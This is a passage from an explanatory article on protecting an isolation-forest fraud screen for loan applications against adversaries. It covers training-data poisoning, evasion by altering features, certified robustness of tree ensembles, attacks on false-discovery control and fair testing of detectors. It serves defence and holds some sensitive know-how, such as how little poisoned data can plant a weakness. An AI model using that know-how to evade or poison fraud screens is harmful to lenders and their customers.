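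Ozbek and colleagues also made the test easier for all the detectors by setting a new threshold for each contaminated one using clean, labelled data, which an operator may not have. And they didn't choose the added readings to do as much damage as possible to any particular detector. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* reports contamination tests in which ordinary isolation forests were less robust than forests built on ensembles of neural networks. The stable result on one water system is therefore weak evidence that a forest can withstand deliberate contamination.

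Other models may be vulnerable to much smaller changes. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that altering 0.001% of the training data was enough to plant a hidden weakness in models that classify network traffic. The models' performance on clean data didn't change, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the weakness. The paper also warns that frequent retraining and data sharing expose such models to more attacks.

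An isolation forest is harder to influence with so few records. In the lender's data, 0.001% is two of the 200,000 applications, and only about one tree in 400 would include either of them. But the loan model behind the forest may be easier to influence, so the lender should check new training data for both models.

Three precautions would make deliberate contamination harder.

The lender can wait until most frauds have been discovered before using applications as reference data. If that takes about 60 days, it can fit the forest on applications that are 60 to 90 days old. But the delay also means that honest customers with a new kind of loan are flagged for two months longer, unless reviewers approve some of their applications early.

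Reviewers can also check a random sample of the data before each refit. If a gang supplied 2% of the data, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of the gang's applications. But a single application may look legitimate, so reviewers should see it next to others from the same device or with nearly identical values.

**Limits per sender.** The lender can score all of a sender's applications but add only a few to the reference data. With a limit of five per device in each 30-day window, a gang would need 120 devices to supply 600 applications. Limits by bank account or address help when devices are cheap. A broker who submits applications for many honest customers needs a separate limit, or the reference data will include too few of their applications.

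The old forest that the lender keeps running to measure long-term trends can also reveal contamination, if the lender fitted it on carefully checked data. The important cases are those that the old forest flags and the new one passes. If their number rises from the usual five or so a day to forty, reviewers should find out why before the new forest takes over. The cause might be harmless, such as an influx of heat-pump customers, or it might be a gang contaminating the training data. Comparing each forest only with last month's isn't enough, because slow contamination may cause little change from one month to the next.

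Filtering training data can also limit the damage to the model that the screen protects. Frederickson and colleagues added one harmful point to 50 legitimate ones, which lowered a classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a filter that removed points far from their neighbours, accuracy fell only to about 94%. They note that a harmful point must stay closer to ordinary data to pass a stricter filter, which usually makes it less damaging. A strict filter also removes legitimate data after a change in traffic, so reviewers should check what it rejects.

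### What guarantees cover

No published guarantee seems to limit how much an adversary can lower an isolation forest's score, and the theory from Zheng and colleagues doesn't deal with adversaries. The word "robust" in a method's name may not mean that the method resists adversaries. In *Robust Isolation Forest using Soft Sparse Random Projection and Valley Emphasis Method* (2025), it refers to working well across different kinds of dataset.

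Related tree ensembles do have robustness guarantees. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) consider an adversary who can change at most b features of an input, by any amount. They randomly divide the features into 2b + 1 groups and train one classification tree on each group. Changing b features can affect at most b trees, so at least b + 1 are unaffected. They repeat this with new random groups to build a larger forest, in which most trees are still unaffected.

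The guarantee limits how many trees the adversary can affect, but the other trees can still be wrong. Each tree also uses fewer features, so the method needs enough informative features to distribute among the trees.

An isolation forest averages path lengths instead of taking a vote, so a minority of affected trees can still change its decision. Suppose the lender divides its features into three groups and an application has an average path of 5.7 cuts, for a score of 0.68. If the sender changes one feature and this raises the average path in a third of the trees to 12.5 cuts, the overall average rises to about 8 and the score falls to 0.58, below the threshold.

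The lender could let the three groups vote on whether to flag an application. One changed feature could then affect only one vote. But a genuine, very unusual value in one feature would also affect only one vote, so the screen would miss applications that are unusual in only one feature. With five features, protecting against two changes would require five groups of one feature each, so no tree could detect an unusual combination of features.

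Guarantees also exist for bias in training data. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) concerns decision trees, so it doesn't cover an isolation forest's score either.

The guarantees for conformal p-values also fail if an adversary can influence ordinary inputs, because those inputs are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, measured the effect on the share of false discoveries. They fitted an isolation forest on card transactions and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to batches of 900 genuine transactions and 100 frauds, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. They then altered the p-values of a few genuine transactions so that those transactions looked anomalous.

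| p-values altered | False discovery rate before | False discovery rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 8% | 17% |
| 10 | 9% | 23% |
| 20 | 9% | 31% |

Altering some p-values can also cause unaltered transactions to be flagged, because the procedure's cutoff rises with the number of flags. With 20 altered p-values, the average number of flags rose from 58 to 89, so about eleven of the additional flags were on unaltered transactions. This is a severe test, since the simulated adversary knew which transactions were genuine and could change p-values directly. Still, a lender worried about somebody flooding its reviewers could use a fixed threshold for each application, so that altering 20 applications would add at most 20 flags.

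### Testing a screen fairly

A test against adversaries should include attacks that were not used to design the detector. The lender can set aside at least one family of attacks until it has fixed the features, forest and threshold. The test should also include alterations of different sizes. Devos and colleagues tested a detector that flags inputs when the classifier is uncertain. On one dataset, its average score was 0.017 for ordinary inputs, 0.68 for the smallest alterations and 0.008 for the largest. The largest alterations scored low because the classifier was confidently wrong about them, and a test with only small alterations would have missed this failure.

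At least one tester should know how the screen works, since Frederickson and colleagues note that relying on secrecy has proved ineffective in computer security. They distinguish adversaries with perfect, limited and no knowledge of a system. Perfect knowledge may be unrealistic, but testing with it shows the worst case. The lender can report results for all three levels and the number of attempts each tester was allowed. An altered application should count as a success only if it passes the screen and still causes the harm.

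Detection rates are comparable only at the same false alarm rate. *Nowhere to Hide* compares its detector with several others on CIFAR-10, including these:

| Detector | False alarm rate | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with isolation forest | 10.0% | 95.6% |
| NIC | 10.1% | 81.5% |
| Feature squeezing | 5.1% | 26.0% |
| MagNet | 0.8% | 7.2% |

The comparison with NIC is fair in this respect, but the other detectors might have caught many more altered images if their thresholds had also allowed 10% false alarms. Devos and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting the detection rate against coverage, the share of ordinary inputs that the detector accepts. An operator who can tolerate 1% false alarms can read off the detection rate at 99% coverage.

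The test also needs enough ordinary inputs to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Ten false alarms among 100 images are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 18%. To measure a rate near 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the lender needs about 10,000 ordinary applications.

The lender should test the loan model with no defences, with only the forest, with only the other defences, and with all of them. It should use the same applications each time and report results separately for harmful and harmless ones. If removing the forest barely changes the number of successful attacks, the lender can drop the forest and stop delaying the honest applicants it flags.
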